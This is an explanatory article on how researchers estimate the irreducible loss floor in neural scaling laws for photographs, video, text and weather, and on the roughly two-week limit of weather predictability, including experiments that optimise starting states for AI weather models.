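The true floor is unknown for photographs, video and weather, so researchers train models of increasing size, plot the loss and estimate the level at which the curve would flatten. The estimate depends on the shape they assume for the curve.

### A constant plus a power law

In 2020 Henighan and colleagues fitted one formula to models of images, video and mathematics problems:

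L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here L is the loss, and x is the model's size, the amount of training data or the computing power used in training. The other three quantities come from the fit. The second term shrinks towards zero as x grows, so L∞ is the loss the curve approaches. Henighan and colleagues interpret L∞ as the entropy of the data and the second term as the KL divergence between the data and the model.

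The models were transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Interpreting L∞ as the floor for the data requires not only a close fit but also that a large enough transformer can represent the true distribution, that training finds it, and that the power law holds far beyond the largest model anyone has trained. If any of these conditions fails, L∞ may only be a plateau for transformers. Curves for computing power are a safer guide than curves for model size, because the largest models had not fully converged when training ended.

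Many studies leave out the constant and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of x. Differentiating the formula gives the slope of that line:

slope = −α × (L − L∞)/L

The apparent exponent is the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. If the true exponent α is 0.3 and 90% of the loss is irreducible, the apparent exponent is 0.03.

### Photographs

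The image data were about 100 million photographs from the web, shrunk to 8, 16 or 32 pixels on each side. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. The models predicted these values, called tokens, one at a time, row by row. The fits to computing power, measured in petaflop-days (one is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second), gave the following floors:

| Image size | Tokens | Floor per token (nats) | Floor per image (nats) | Petaflop-days needed to come within 1 nat per image |
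|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 192 | 3.13 | 602 | 1,900 |
| 16×16 | 768 | 2.64 | 2,026 | 17 billion |
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 2.21 | 6,806 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

Treating all 256 possible values as equally likely would give a loss of 5.55 nats per token. Neighbouring pixels are more alike at higher resolution, so each token is easier to predict, but the image has more tokens and the floor for the whole image rises.

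The floor for 8×8 images has the best support because models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of it, so the extrapolation is short. Fits to the amount of data instead of computing power gave floors of 599 nats for 8×8 images and 2,013 for 16×16, both within 1% of the values in the table. The 32×32 floor depends on a much longer extrapolation. At one petaflop-day, the fitted curve is still about 440 nats per image above that floor, and halving the gap would take about 1,000 times as much computing.

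A gap of a few hundred nats can contain a lot of useful information, even though it looks small on a plot of total loss. On the fitted curve for 32×32 images, increasing the model size from 10 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the loss by only 4%, from 2.41 to 2.32 nats per token. Over a whole image, this is about 290 nats, more than 40 times the information in a label that picks one of a thousand kinds of object.

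Small reductions in loss near the floor can still be useful. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image-generation models to name objects, the error kept falling as the models grew, even after the image-generation loss had nearly levelled off. Learning to generate images first greatly helped large models but made little difference to small ones. Models of the same design overfitted when trained only to classify.

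Most of the floor seems to come from detail that people would not mention when describing an image. In another experiment, models of about a billion parameters extracted roughly 8 nats of information about a 32×32 image from an average caption, or about 0.1% of the estimated floor for an image of that size. A better model might extract more, although many web captions have little to do with the picture.

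### Video

For video, Henighan and colleagues used about 700,000 videos averaging half a second each, about 100 hours in total. They shrank each frame to 64×64 pixels, then used a separate neural network to compress it into a 16×16 grid of codes, each chosen from a list of 4,096. Each code was one token, so a clip of 16 frames became 4,096 tokens.

The fitted floor was 0.95 nats per token from the curve for computing power and 1.01 from the curve for model size. At 4,096 tokens per clip, that is about 3,890 or 4,140 nats per clip. Using the lower figure, the 16 frames average about 243 nats each, while a single photograph in the same code has an estimated floor of 1,047 nats. If the first frame were as hard to predict as a photograph, the other 15 would average about 190 nats each. They would be easier to predict because most of a frame resembles the one before it.

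Finzi and colleagues later estimated the video floor at 1.15 nats per token, or 4,710 nats per clip, without training new video models. The 2020 curves had left out embedding parameters, which convert tokens and their positions into the numbers a network works with and convert its output back into tokens. Finzi and colleagues took points from the published curves, added an estimate of the missing parameters and refitted them. For video, this correction raises a count of 10,000 parameters to about 142,000 but adds less than 1% to a count of a billion. The same fall in loss then occurs over a narrower range of sizes, so the new curve is steeper and levels off sooner. Its exponent for computing power is about 0.27, up from 0.14.

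The change moves about 820 nats per clip from the reducible part of the loss to the irreducible part. A model with a loss of 1.25 nats per token would be 0.30 above the old floor but only 0.10 above the new one, so its apparent room for improvement would shrink by two-thirds.

The two fits also contradict each other. The original curve for model size drops below the new floor of 1.15 at about 130 million parameters, where the correction adds only about 2%. If real models followed that curve, their loss is already below the new floor. A reasonable estimate for the video floor is about 1 nat per token, with an uncertainty of at least 10 to 20%.

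Even an exact figure would be a floor for the codes, not for the scene. A 64×64 frame has 12,288 colour values, which could hold up to 68,000 nats, but its 256 codes can hold at most 2,130, and any other information in the frame is lost before it reaches the model. The estimated floor also depends on the encoding. It rose from 1,047 to 3,246 nats per image when Henighan and colleagues compressed the same photographs into a 32×32 grid of codes instead of a 16×16 grid.

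Compression can lower or raise the floor. Removing unpredictable detail from the target lowers it, which is one reason to forecast in a learned representation. But removing detail from the inputs can raise it, since a few lost pixels might have shown which way a distant ball was moving. A floor of 4,000 nats per clip doesn't show how predictable the ball's landing point is. The ball's path might be almost fully predictable while the texture of the grass accounts for thousands of nats, or the ball might be too small to appear in the codes.

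### Text

Henighan and colleagues found no usable floor for text with the same method in 2020. Language-model loss fell as a plain power law, with exponents of 0.070 for model size and 0.048 for computing power, and even the largest models of the time did not yield a meaningful estimate of the entropy of language.

Hoffmann and colleagues published a fit with a constant in 2022. People usually call it the Chinchilla fit, after the language model in the same study. Finzi and colleagues give it in this form, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

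L = 1.69 + (4.91 × 10^7/N)^0.339 + (1.49 × 10^9/D)^0.285

A text token is usually a word or part of a word. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.085 + 0.142, or about 1.92 nats per token. The last two terms are the reducible part, which is 0.23 nats, or 12% of the loss. If the true floor were 0.1 nats higher, the reducible part would shrink by almost half.

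Later work gives reasons to treat the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 as provisional. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) warn that such constants are sensitive to the choice of data points and formula, and cite a 2024 attempt by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues to replicate the Chinchilla fit. Chen and Ni's team found a text floor of 0.607 nats per token for a mixture of science, code, books and wiki pages. This doesn't correct the Chinchilla figure, because the two studies used different text. Language has no single entropy, since the floor depends on the collection of text and how it is divided into tokens.

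The 3,890 nats in a half-second video clip equal the floor for about 2,300 tokens of text, or several pages, at 1.69 nats per token. Video therefore contains a lot of information that no model could predict, but this comparison doesn't show how much there is to learn from video.

### Structure and randomness in different kinds of data

Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity, the amount of structure that a predictor with limited computing power can learn from a dataset. They trained models of up to 160 million parameters on web text, chess games and 32×32-pixel greyscale images, with the same limit on computing power for each. Text had the most structure, followed by chess. The images had the most total information but the least structure, and more than 99% of their information was random to the model.

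This figure doesn't measure the floor, because a larger model could find structure in some of the apparent randomness, just as larger image models kept improving in the 2020 experiments. A high random share also isn't specific to images, since structure was a tiny fraction of the total for text and chess too.

For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues combined published scaling laws with their rough estimate of structure, the area between the loss curve and its final value. Suppose a very large model trains once on D tokens, so that its loss after u tokens is E + (D₀/u)^β, where E is the floor. The area is then

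structure ≈ β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

The random part is the final loss per token multiplied by D. The listed fitted constants give the following totals for a trillion tokens.

| Data | Structure (billion nats) | Randomness (billion nats) | Structure's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 62 | 1,846 | 3.3% |
| Photographs, 32×32 pixels | 3.5 | 2,305 | 0.15% |
| Photographs, 32×32 grid of codes | 9.6 | 3,328 | 0.29% |
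| Video, 16×16 grid of codes per frame | 5.2 | 1,152 | 0.45% |

Text has at least six times as much learnable structure per token as any other kind of data in the table. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks, but they caution that more structure does not guarantee better results on any particular task.

The table compares structure per token, but tokens differ between kinds of data. A token of text is a word or part of one, whereas a token of a raw photograph is the brightness of one colour in one pixel. Compressing photographs into codes nearly triples the structure per token, even though compression only removes information. Comparing per hour of recording or per file could give a different order. The image and video rows also depend on the 2020 curves, including the doubtful video fit.

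### When the constant is not an entropy

In one of the 2020 experiments, the floor was known to be zero because the models answered computer-generated mathematics problems, and each question determines its answer. On a test set of problems harder than those in training, however, the fitted constant was 0.28 nats per character in the fit against model size and 0.14 in the fit against computing power. Henighan and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy should be zero here. A model can keep failing at harder problems after it has mastered the easier ones, and this failure appears in the fit as a nonzero constant.

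Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a similar result in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained networks called autoencoders to reconstruct the internal activity of the language model GPT-4 from a few active units out of as many as 16 million. Adding a constant greatly improved the fit of their scaling laws, although at first they did not see why there should be one. With 32 active units, their formula gives an irreducible error of about 20% of the error from always predicting the average. But an infinitely wide autoencoder could, as they point out, reconstruct the activity perfectly even with only one active unit, so the true limit is zero.

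Gao and colleagues suggest that part of the activity is unstructured noise, and that widening the autoencoder reduces the error from this noise so slowly that its exponent is close to zero. An error term with an exponent of 0.01 falls by only 13% when the model becomes a million times larger, so no realistic experiment could distinguish it from a constant.

A limited range of measurements may not determine the constant, even when one exists. The table compares two made-up curves, 1 + x^(−0.3) and 0.5 + 1.5x^(−0.176), where x is computing power relative to the smallest run.

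| Computing power | Loss with a floor of 1.0 | Loss with a floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3.2 | 1.71 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02 | 0.63 |

Over the first tenfold increase, the two curves differ by at most about 1%, even though one floor is twice the other. A researcher who measured only that range could easily choose the wrong curve.

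Chen and colleagues compared two designs for models that take images as well as text, using six levels of computing power that spanned a factor of ten. They assumed that both designs had the same floor because both used the same examples, but said their measurements could not confirm this structural assumption. Moving the shared floor by up to 10% in either direction raised the squared error of the fit by at most 27%. It also moved the predicted point at which one design overtakes the other from 4.8 × 10^21 operations to 9.0 × 10^21.

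Chen and colleagues' curves, fitted to smaller runs, still predicted runs with 2.5 to 5 times as much computing to within about 2%. This accuracy is poor evidence for the fitted floors, because curves with quite different floors would make almost the same predictions over such a short range. The floor of 0.403 nats that they fitted for images with text isn't a floor for images, since their loss counted only the text tokens.

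Henighan and colleagues found a reason to doubt that their power laws hold indefinitely. A model that sees each token once cannot do better than the best model anyone could train on those tokens, so the loss curve for computing power should never pass below the loss curve for data. For 8×8 and 16×16 images, the extrapolated curves eventually cross, so at least one of the fitted trends must fail by then. They suspected that the curve for computing power bends, but were not sure.

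Some researchers leave out the constant, which avoids spurious floors from bad fits but can hide real ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion*, trained five image-compression models with between 68.5 million and 1 billion parameters. They describe the irreducible term as entropy, then fit a power law without a constant, which they say amounts to fitting the reducible part alone. But fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the total loss doesn't remove the constant. Their exponent for model size was 0.0147, so halving the loss would take about 3 × 10^20 times as many parameters. By the slope formula, a true exponent of 0.15 with 90% of the loss irreducible would look almost the same over this range. The constant would not be the entropy of the images in any case, because their loss combines compressed file size with reconstruction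 error.

Of the floors in this section so far, only the one for 8×8 photographs has strong support, because models came close to it and fits to different quantities agree. But agreement among transformers can't rule out a pattern that they all miss. In the Rule 30 experiments, for example, the loss was completely flat even though the true floor was zero.

### Weather

Weather models usually train on squared error, so a constant term in their scaling laws would be an average variance, not an entropy. Most studies use ERA5, a reconstruction of the weather since the mid-twentieth century that combines observations with a physics-based model. Scaling-law fits also guide the training of models for atoms and biological sequences, according to *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026).

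Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, trained five AI weather models to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. They note that chaos limits predictability, but they fitted power laws with no constant term. The exponent for data ranged from 0.34 for SFNO to 0.51 for Aurora, so ten times as much data cut the loss by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2.

These power laws cannot hold indefinitely. If Aurora's did, a thousand times as much data would cut its loss by a factor of 34, and still more data would push the loss towards zero, even though the model's input is a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart at the equator, which omits finer detail. The steep slopes do suggest that the loss was still some way above the floor. Fitted exponents are normally below 1, so by the slope formula at least a third of SFNO's loss and half of Aurora's must have been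 reducible over the fitted range. The forecasts also covered only six hours, which gives errors little time to grow. Yu and colleagues found that two of the models did well with a single layer, and suggest that weather changes over six hours are close to linear.

Subramanian and colleagues scaled further, until the trend broke. They trained a deliberately simple transformer, in sizes from 0.7 million to 457 million parameters, on 38 years of hourly ERA5 data with 71 variables. For each compute budget C, they found the model size and training length that gave the lowest loss. The best model size grew as C^0.584, and the best number of training samples grew as C^0.431. At the largest of these budgets, a model with 204 million parameters matched GraphCast, a leading AI weather model, after about six hours of training on 32 GPUs.

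They then trained two larger models to test the extrapolation.

| Parameters | Computing power, relative to the largest fitted run | Passes through the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 385 million | 5 times | About 6 | Stalled above the predicted loss |
| 1.24 billion | 37.5 times | About 14 | Stalled above the predicted loss |

Subramanian and colleagues think the most likely cause is overfitting from seeing the same data repeatedly. The archive has about 333,000 hourly training samples but far fewer independent ones, because the weather at one hour closely resembles the weather at the next. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training data, narrowed the gap between training and validation loss in the larger model but did not bring the validation loss down to the predicted value.

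A shortage of data could plausibly explain the plateau, and Subramanian and colleagues point out that language models also gain less and less from repeated text. But the evidence is also consistent with a real floor. A large model that has learned everything predictable can still lower its training loss by memorising the unpredictable part of the data, which opens the same gap between training and validation loss. Regularisation couldn't push the validation loss below a real floor either. Training the same models on many more independent years of weather, perhaps from simulations, would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the loss then fell to the predicted value, the shortage of data caused the plateau.

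Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the coarse grid and six-hour step may also contribute to the floor, because they leave out fast and small-scale motion. Finer data would add inputs and could lower the floor. In the jet-tagging fits by Vigl and colleagues, extra measurements of each particle cut the estimated floor by more than half.

The studies above all fit the loss for a single six-hour step. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, used the same model and training design but measured errors up to 240 hours ahead, feeding each forecast back in as the starting point for the next. They fitted a separate power law, again without a constant, for every variable and lead time. The quality of the fits varied widely. The error pooled over all 71 variables could improve steadily with scale while many individual variables did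 worse at long lead times.

Chaos should produce some of this pattern. As the lead time grows, more of the error becomes irreducible, so by the slope formula the apparent benefit of scale should fade even if a larger model removes the same fraction of the reducible error. But these models were trained only on six-hour steps, and running them on their own forecasts adds errors that different training could reduce. Kiefer and colleagues found that errors in many variables grew fastest during the first day, while errors in geopotential, which describes the height of pressure surfaces, grew fastest in the middle of the forecast. A single floor fitted to the pooled error would therefore mix variables that have already lost most of their predictability with variables that have lost little of it.

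## How far ahead the weather can be forecast

Weather is the most thoroughly tested case of chaos limiting prediction. For decades, forecasters have checked their predictions against the outcome every day, and researchers have tracked how errors grow in increasingly detailed simulations of the atmosphere. They usually conclude that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. In 2026, an experiment with an AI weather model appeared to double that limit.

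### When a forecast stops being useful

The horizon depends partly on how a study scores its forecasts. A common score is the anomaly correlation, which researchers compute by subtracting the seasonal normal from both the forecast and the outcome at every point on a map, then correlating the two sets of departures. Most studies apply the score to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 kilometres up, because it shows the large-scale pattern of highs and lows. By convention, a forecast counts as useful while the correlation is at least 0.6.

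If a forecast varies as much as real weather does, the correlation also determines its squared error. Suppose both sets of departures have mean zero, variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with each other. Expanding the square gives

average squared error = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Multiplying each forecast's departure from the seasonal normal by ρ moves the forecast towards normal and lowers its mean squared error to σ²(1 − ρ²). Always forecasting the seasonal normal gives an error of σ².

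| Correlation | Error of the forecast (in units of σ²) | Error after moving it towards normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Below a correlation of 0.5, a single forecast is less accurate than the seasonal normal, although it still contains some information. At zero correlation, researchers call the error saturated. It is then 2σ², the same as between two days picked at random from the same season. For the same forecasts, the horizon is longer if it is measured to saturation than if it is measured to a correlation of 0.6.

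### Where the two weeks came from

The two-week figure dates from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who were assessing plans for a worldwide weather-observing system. They used three early computer models of the global atmosphere, running each from slightly different starting states. Lorenz (1982) recounts in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* that they chose five days as a reasonable estimate of how long a small error takes to double. At that rate an error grows sevenfold in two weeks, so the two-week limit applies when the starting error is about one-seventh of the maximum.

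The evidence behind the figure was uneven. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, trace the five-day doubling time to just one of the models, built by Mintz and Arakawa. They quote the report's finding that the Northern Hemisphere lost all predictability after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the shape of the starting error. In another model, small errors grew slowly for a month before they began to double every six or seven days. The limit given in the report was about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer. A first-person account in *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR* describes a similar early experiment, shown to Charney, in which the error seemed to peak at about three weeks.

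Better models soon showed that errors grow faster. In 1969, Smagorinsky found that they doubled in three days. Lorenz then measured error growth using forecasts that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had already made. The centre's Wednesday and Thursday forecasts for Friday come from the same model. On Thursday, the two runs differ by the error of Wednesday's one-day forecast, and by Friday this difference has grown. Comparing many such pairs shows how quickly errors would grow if the model were perfect, which gives an upper bound on predictability. Comparing the forecasts with the actual weather shows how quickly errors grow in practice, which gives a lower bound.

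Lorenz used 100 days of forecasts from the winter of 1980–81. The average difference after one day was 25 metres in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, and it took about 3.5 days to double. Larger differences grew more slowly, so Lorenz fitted the curve

dE/dt = aE − bE²

where E is the root-mean-square difference. The first term makes small errors grow exponentially, and the second makes them level off. The best fit gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors and a maximum of 110 metres. With these values, a difference of 25 metres takes about 14 days to reach 95% of the maximum.

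Lorenz thought ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. He also gave a pessimistic view, in which more realistic models would keep shortening the time errors take to double and so lower the upper bound on predictability. The doubling time did shorten, to about 1.5 days in a 2002 study by Simmons and Hollingsworth, but forecasts improved because the errors in their starting states and in the models shrank.

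### Simulated twins

Modern estimates of the intrinsic limit mostly come from twin experiments, in which researchers run one model twice from nearly identical starting states and treat one run as the real atmosphere. Because the same model produces both runs, forecast errors can come only from the difference in starting states.

In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used ECMWF's operational model, with grid points about 9 kilometres apart. They ran sets of ten forecasts from six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The differences between starting states matched forecasters' real uncertainty in one version and were a tenth as large in the other, which the team regarded as nearly perfect knowledge of the atmosphere. They defined the predictability limit as the time when the spread between the ten runs stopped growing.

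Weather in the middle latitudes became unpredictable after 10 to 12 days with realistic starting errors, and after 14 to 15 days with errors a tenth as large. The anomaly correlation gave a similar result, falling to 0.6 after about 10 days with the realistic errors and 13 to 15 days with the smaller ones. Fifteen days ahead, one run with the smaller errors forecast slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States. In fact, northern Europe had a severe cold spell, and most of the United States was near normal.

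To see whether still smaller errors would help, Zhang and colleagues fitted the equation

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

where ε is the error variance divided by its maximum. Without b, this has the same form as Lorenz's curve, and every tenfold improvement in the starting state would add the same number of days. With b above zero, even an error of zero starts to grow. They interpret b as new error spreading upwards from thunderstorms and other small-scale motion. In their fit, reducing the initial ε to one ten-billionth hardly extended the forecast, perhaps by hours or even minutes.

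This extrapolation depends on the equation, which they tested with only two sizes of starting error. They also ran one pair of forecasts with a different model on a finer, 3-kilometre grid. Errors grew in much the same way, but those runs lasted only ten days, too short to show when errors saturate. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method and the experiments, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) responds to them.

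*Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (Judt, 2018) started from a much smaller error, random temperature differences with a standard deviation of 0.01 °C. The model had a 4-kilometre grid, fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly. Judt defined the forecast limit as the time when the squared difference between two runs reaches twice the normal variance of the weather, the 2σ² above. The runs needed so much computing that Judt made only three pairs, and only one pair ran long enough to reach the limit, on day 17. Judt therefore preferred to give the limit as two to three weeks.

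Errors in these runs grew in two stages. At first they doubled in less than an hour, mainly in thunderstorms and along rainy fronts, so halving the starting error would have extended the forecast by less than an hour. After about two days they grew at a steadier rate along with the large storms of the middle latitudes, doubling every 1.6 to 1.8 days. Errors in the stratosphere had not saturated after 20 days. *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions* (Judt, 2020), a second analysis of the same simulations, found that the tropics stay predictable for longer than other regions.

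In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, small features became unpredictable first, as Lorenz's theory of eddies implies. Errors saturated within 3 days for features smaller than 200 kilometres, within 5 days for those smaller than 400 kilometres and within 10 days for those smaller than 1,000 kilometres. The two-week limit therefore applies to the pattern of highs and lows, not to smaller features such as thunderstorms.

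### What forecasters achieve

According to Zhang and colleagues, ECMWF's best single forecasts were useful to about 10 days in 2019, compared with 7 days thirty years earlier, a gain of about one day per decade. Hurricane track forecasts improved at nearly the same rate. In 2016, the US National Hurricane Center's average track error for Atlantic storms was smaller five days ahead than it had been two days ahead in 1990. AI models are now used alongside physics-based ones. Shen and colleagues cite an AI model called FengWu, whose developers reported in 2023 that it had extended skilful global forecasts beyond 10 days.

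Forecasters can predict further ahead by giving probabilities. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and the share of runs that predict an event gives its probability. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) examined a year of ECMWF's 32-day ensemble forecasts, corrected for known biases. To score a forecast, they took the probability it gave that a variable would fall below a certain value, and subtracted 1 if it did or 0 if it did not. They squared this difference and integrated over all values. They defined the horizon as the lead time at which the ensemble stopped doing significantly better than the long-run distribution for the same place and season.

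The forecast horizon was 16 to 23 days for conditions at a single place and time, depending on the variable and region, and considerably longer for averages over time or large areas. In 2013, forecasts of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow-moving pattern of tropical wind and rain, were skilful up to about 27 days ahead, a gain of roughly one day per year since 2004.

These practical horizons can be longer than the intrinsic limit in the twin experiments because an ensemble passes the test if it is slightly but reliably better than the long-run distribution, even when each of its runs is a poor forecast. Buizza and Leutbecher also cite a 2008 study by Kleeman that used the KL divergence between the forecast and long-run distributions, which on average equals the reduction in log loss from knowing the starting state. In a coarse model that Kleeman treated as perfect, the divergence took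 about 45 days to vanish in the middle latitudes.

| Source | What it treated as perfect | How it defined the limit | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney and colleagues | The model | Extrapolation from errors that double in five days | About 2 weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model, with starting errors a tenth of today's | Spread between runs stops growing | 14–15 days, middle latitudes |
| Judt | The model, with starting errors of 0.01 °C | Squared difference reaches twice the normal variance | 17 days, from one pair of runs |
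| Buizza and Leutbecher | Nothing | Ensemble no longer beats the long-run distribution | 16–23 days |
| ECMWF's single forecasts in 2019 | Nothing | Anomaly correlation falls to 0.6 | About 10 days |

The practical and intrinsic limits can be compared only when both use the same definition. By the 0.6 standard, the gap between them was about three to five days in 2019. Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting the starting error by 20% would extend forecasts by one day and halving it would extend them by two. Cutting the remaining error by another factor of five would add only about one to three more days. At the historical rate of improvement, closing the gap would take decades.

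### Finding a better starting state afterwards

Twin experiments compare simulations with each other, so the limit they give could be wrong if the models are unrealistic. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) asked whether any starting state would let an AI model follow the real atmosphere for longer. They used a small version of GraphCast, with grid points one degree apart (about 110 kilometres at the equator). GraphCast takes two atmospheric states six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later, then uses its predictions as input to forecast further ahead.

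Training normally adjusts a model's internal weights, while its inputs stay fixed. Vonich and Hakim did the reverse:

1. They took the starting state from ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which GraphCast was trained, and ran a two-day forecast.
2. They measured the squared error against the ERA5 record of what happened, at every six-hour step.
3. They traced this error back through all the steps to calculate how each number in the starting state affected it.
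4. They changed every number slightly in the direction that reduced the error, and repeated this up to 100 times.
5. They extended the forecast by three days and continued from the improved state, until the forecast reached 14 or 32 days.

Each repetition replaces the starting state x with x − η ∂L/∂x, where L is the forecast's total error and η sets the step size. This is gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, but here it adjusts the starting state of the weather instead of a network's weights. The forecast has to be lengthened gradually because the relation between the starting state and the error becomes very complicated beyond about five days.

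Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 start times, two per day throughout 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. With a 14-day fitting period, the squared error at day ten was 86% lower on average than in forecasts from the original ERA5 states, so the typical error was about 63% lower. The squared error fell in every case, by between 77% and 91%.

For 61 of the dates, they extended the fitting period to 32 days and stored numbers to about 16 digits instead of 7. The error at day 15 was then about the same as an ordinary GraphCast forecast's error at day 5. The anomaly correlation for the 500-hectopascal height stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5 and remained significantly better than in the ordinary forecasts until day 33.

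Vonich and Hakim found that the improved forecasts varied about as much as real weather for most variables, which suggests that the squared error did not fall just because the forecasts were blurred towards average conditions. They also repeated the procedure on 12 dates with MERRA-2, a different reconstruction of the weather, and found improvements at least as large.

### What a good fit can show

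The method finds starting states by using the weather it is supposed to forecast. It shows that good starting states exist for GraphCast, but nobody could have found them when the forecast began. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and leave finding such states in real time to future research.

Almost all of the reported skill also lies within the 32-day period used for fitting. Day 27.5 is inside that period, and day 33 is only one day past it. The 14-day fits are a better test of forecasting because they used no weather data after day 14. Their advantage over ordinary forecasts disappeared near day 30, about 16 days after their last data, which is close to the conventional limit.

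A month-long forecast also requires a very precise starting state. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from slightly different starting states, the differences shrank at first and then doubled about once a day. An error that doubles daily grows a billionfold in 30 days, so the starting state must be correct to about nine digits along the directions in which errors grow fastest. This fits their finding that seven-digit arithmetic limited the fitting period to about two weeks. Yet the total changes they made to the starting states were no larger than the usual uncertainty in weather analyses, so observations could not have distinguished the good states from countless bad ones that were also consistent with the observations.

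A good starting state can exist even if the weather is unpredictable. For example, the doubling rule from Lorenz's 1963 equations, starting from 0.3, gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. Suppose a random disturbance then changes the last value to 0.41. Nobody could have predicted the disturbance, but a start of 0.2996875 reaches 0.41 at the same step without one and follows the same path afterwards. Chaos makes this possible because a tiny change at the start can grow to match a much larger disturbance later. A fitted starting state for GraphCast may likewise contain adjustments that reproduce the effects of later thunderstorms or compensate for the model's errors.

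The fit is still some evidence that the model's dynamics are not badly wrong, because the two input states contain only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they have to reproduce, and a model with badly wrong dynamics would probably have failed. Some of the changes also appear to correct errors in ERA5. On average, the changes strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other studies suggest that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But adding the average change to every starting state lowered the error by only 1 to 2%. Nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each date, so forecasters could not obtain it by correcting a constant bias.

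If the new starting states are closer to the true atmosphere, they should also help a model with different flaws. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving all 732 to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. The squared error of its 500-hectopascal forecasts fell by at most 21%, on day four, when GraphCast improved by 62%. Some forecasts became worse. Pangu-Weather could use only one of the two input states and needed a finer grid, which explains part of the difference. Even so, much of the improvement was probably specific to GraphCast.

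### Separating the starting state from the model

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim tried to separate error in the starting state from error in the model. They first left the ERA5 starting state unchanged and fitted small corrections to GraphCast's weights, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. Corrections with about 90,000 adjustable numbers reduced the error at day ten by 86%, about as much as changing the starting state did. Corrections with only 1,536 numbers, about 0.004% of the model's size, reduced it by 71%. A good fit therefore cannot show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

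They then adjusted the starting state and GraphCast's weights together, using Pangu-Weather to check the changes to the starting state. The procedure accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the ten-day forecasts of both models. If a change helped only GraphCast, the procedure rejected it and adjusted GraphCast's weights instead. The table shows how much the new starting states alone reduced the root-mean-square error for the 500-hectopascal height over ten days.

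| How the starting state was adjusted | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To help GraphCast | 79% | 14% | 64 |
| Only when both models improved | 31% | 21% | 10 |

The gap narrowed mainly because GraphCast's improvement fell by 48 points, while Pangu-Weather's rose by 7. So more than half of the original improvement depended on changes that did not help the other model. GraphCast's total improvement returned to 75% when the weight corrections were included. Those corrections did little on their own and made the forecasts 9% worse on day five, which suggests they were closely fitted to particular starting states.

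The 21% improvement in Pangu-Weather is the best available estimate of how much a better starting state would help, but it is probably too high. Pangu-Weather was used to help choose the changes, so it is no longer an independent test. The two models may also share errors, since ERA5 is the standard for both. If errors double every 1.8 days, as in Judt's simulations, a 21% lower error adds about 0.6 days of lead time. That would be useful to a weather service, but it is far less than the two extra weeks that the first experiment suggested.

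Vonich and Hakim also fitted a separate weight correction for each day of the forecast. This lowered GraphCast's total squared error over ten days by 87%, compared with 79% from changing the starting state alone. The extra freedom makes it easier to fit the details of one stretch of weather without capturing anything general. They write that this result makes them less certain that following the atmosphere for 30 days is evidence of a longer intrinsic limit.

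### Is the two-week limit mistaken?

Shen and colleagues argue that the two-week limit is an extrapolation from 1960s models, not a law of physics, and compare it to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate. They propose calling the limit the "Predictability Limit Hypothesis". They also criticise Lorenz's 1969 model for lacking friction and the process by which large storms draw energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. They quote other early estimates that were closer to three weeks.

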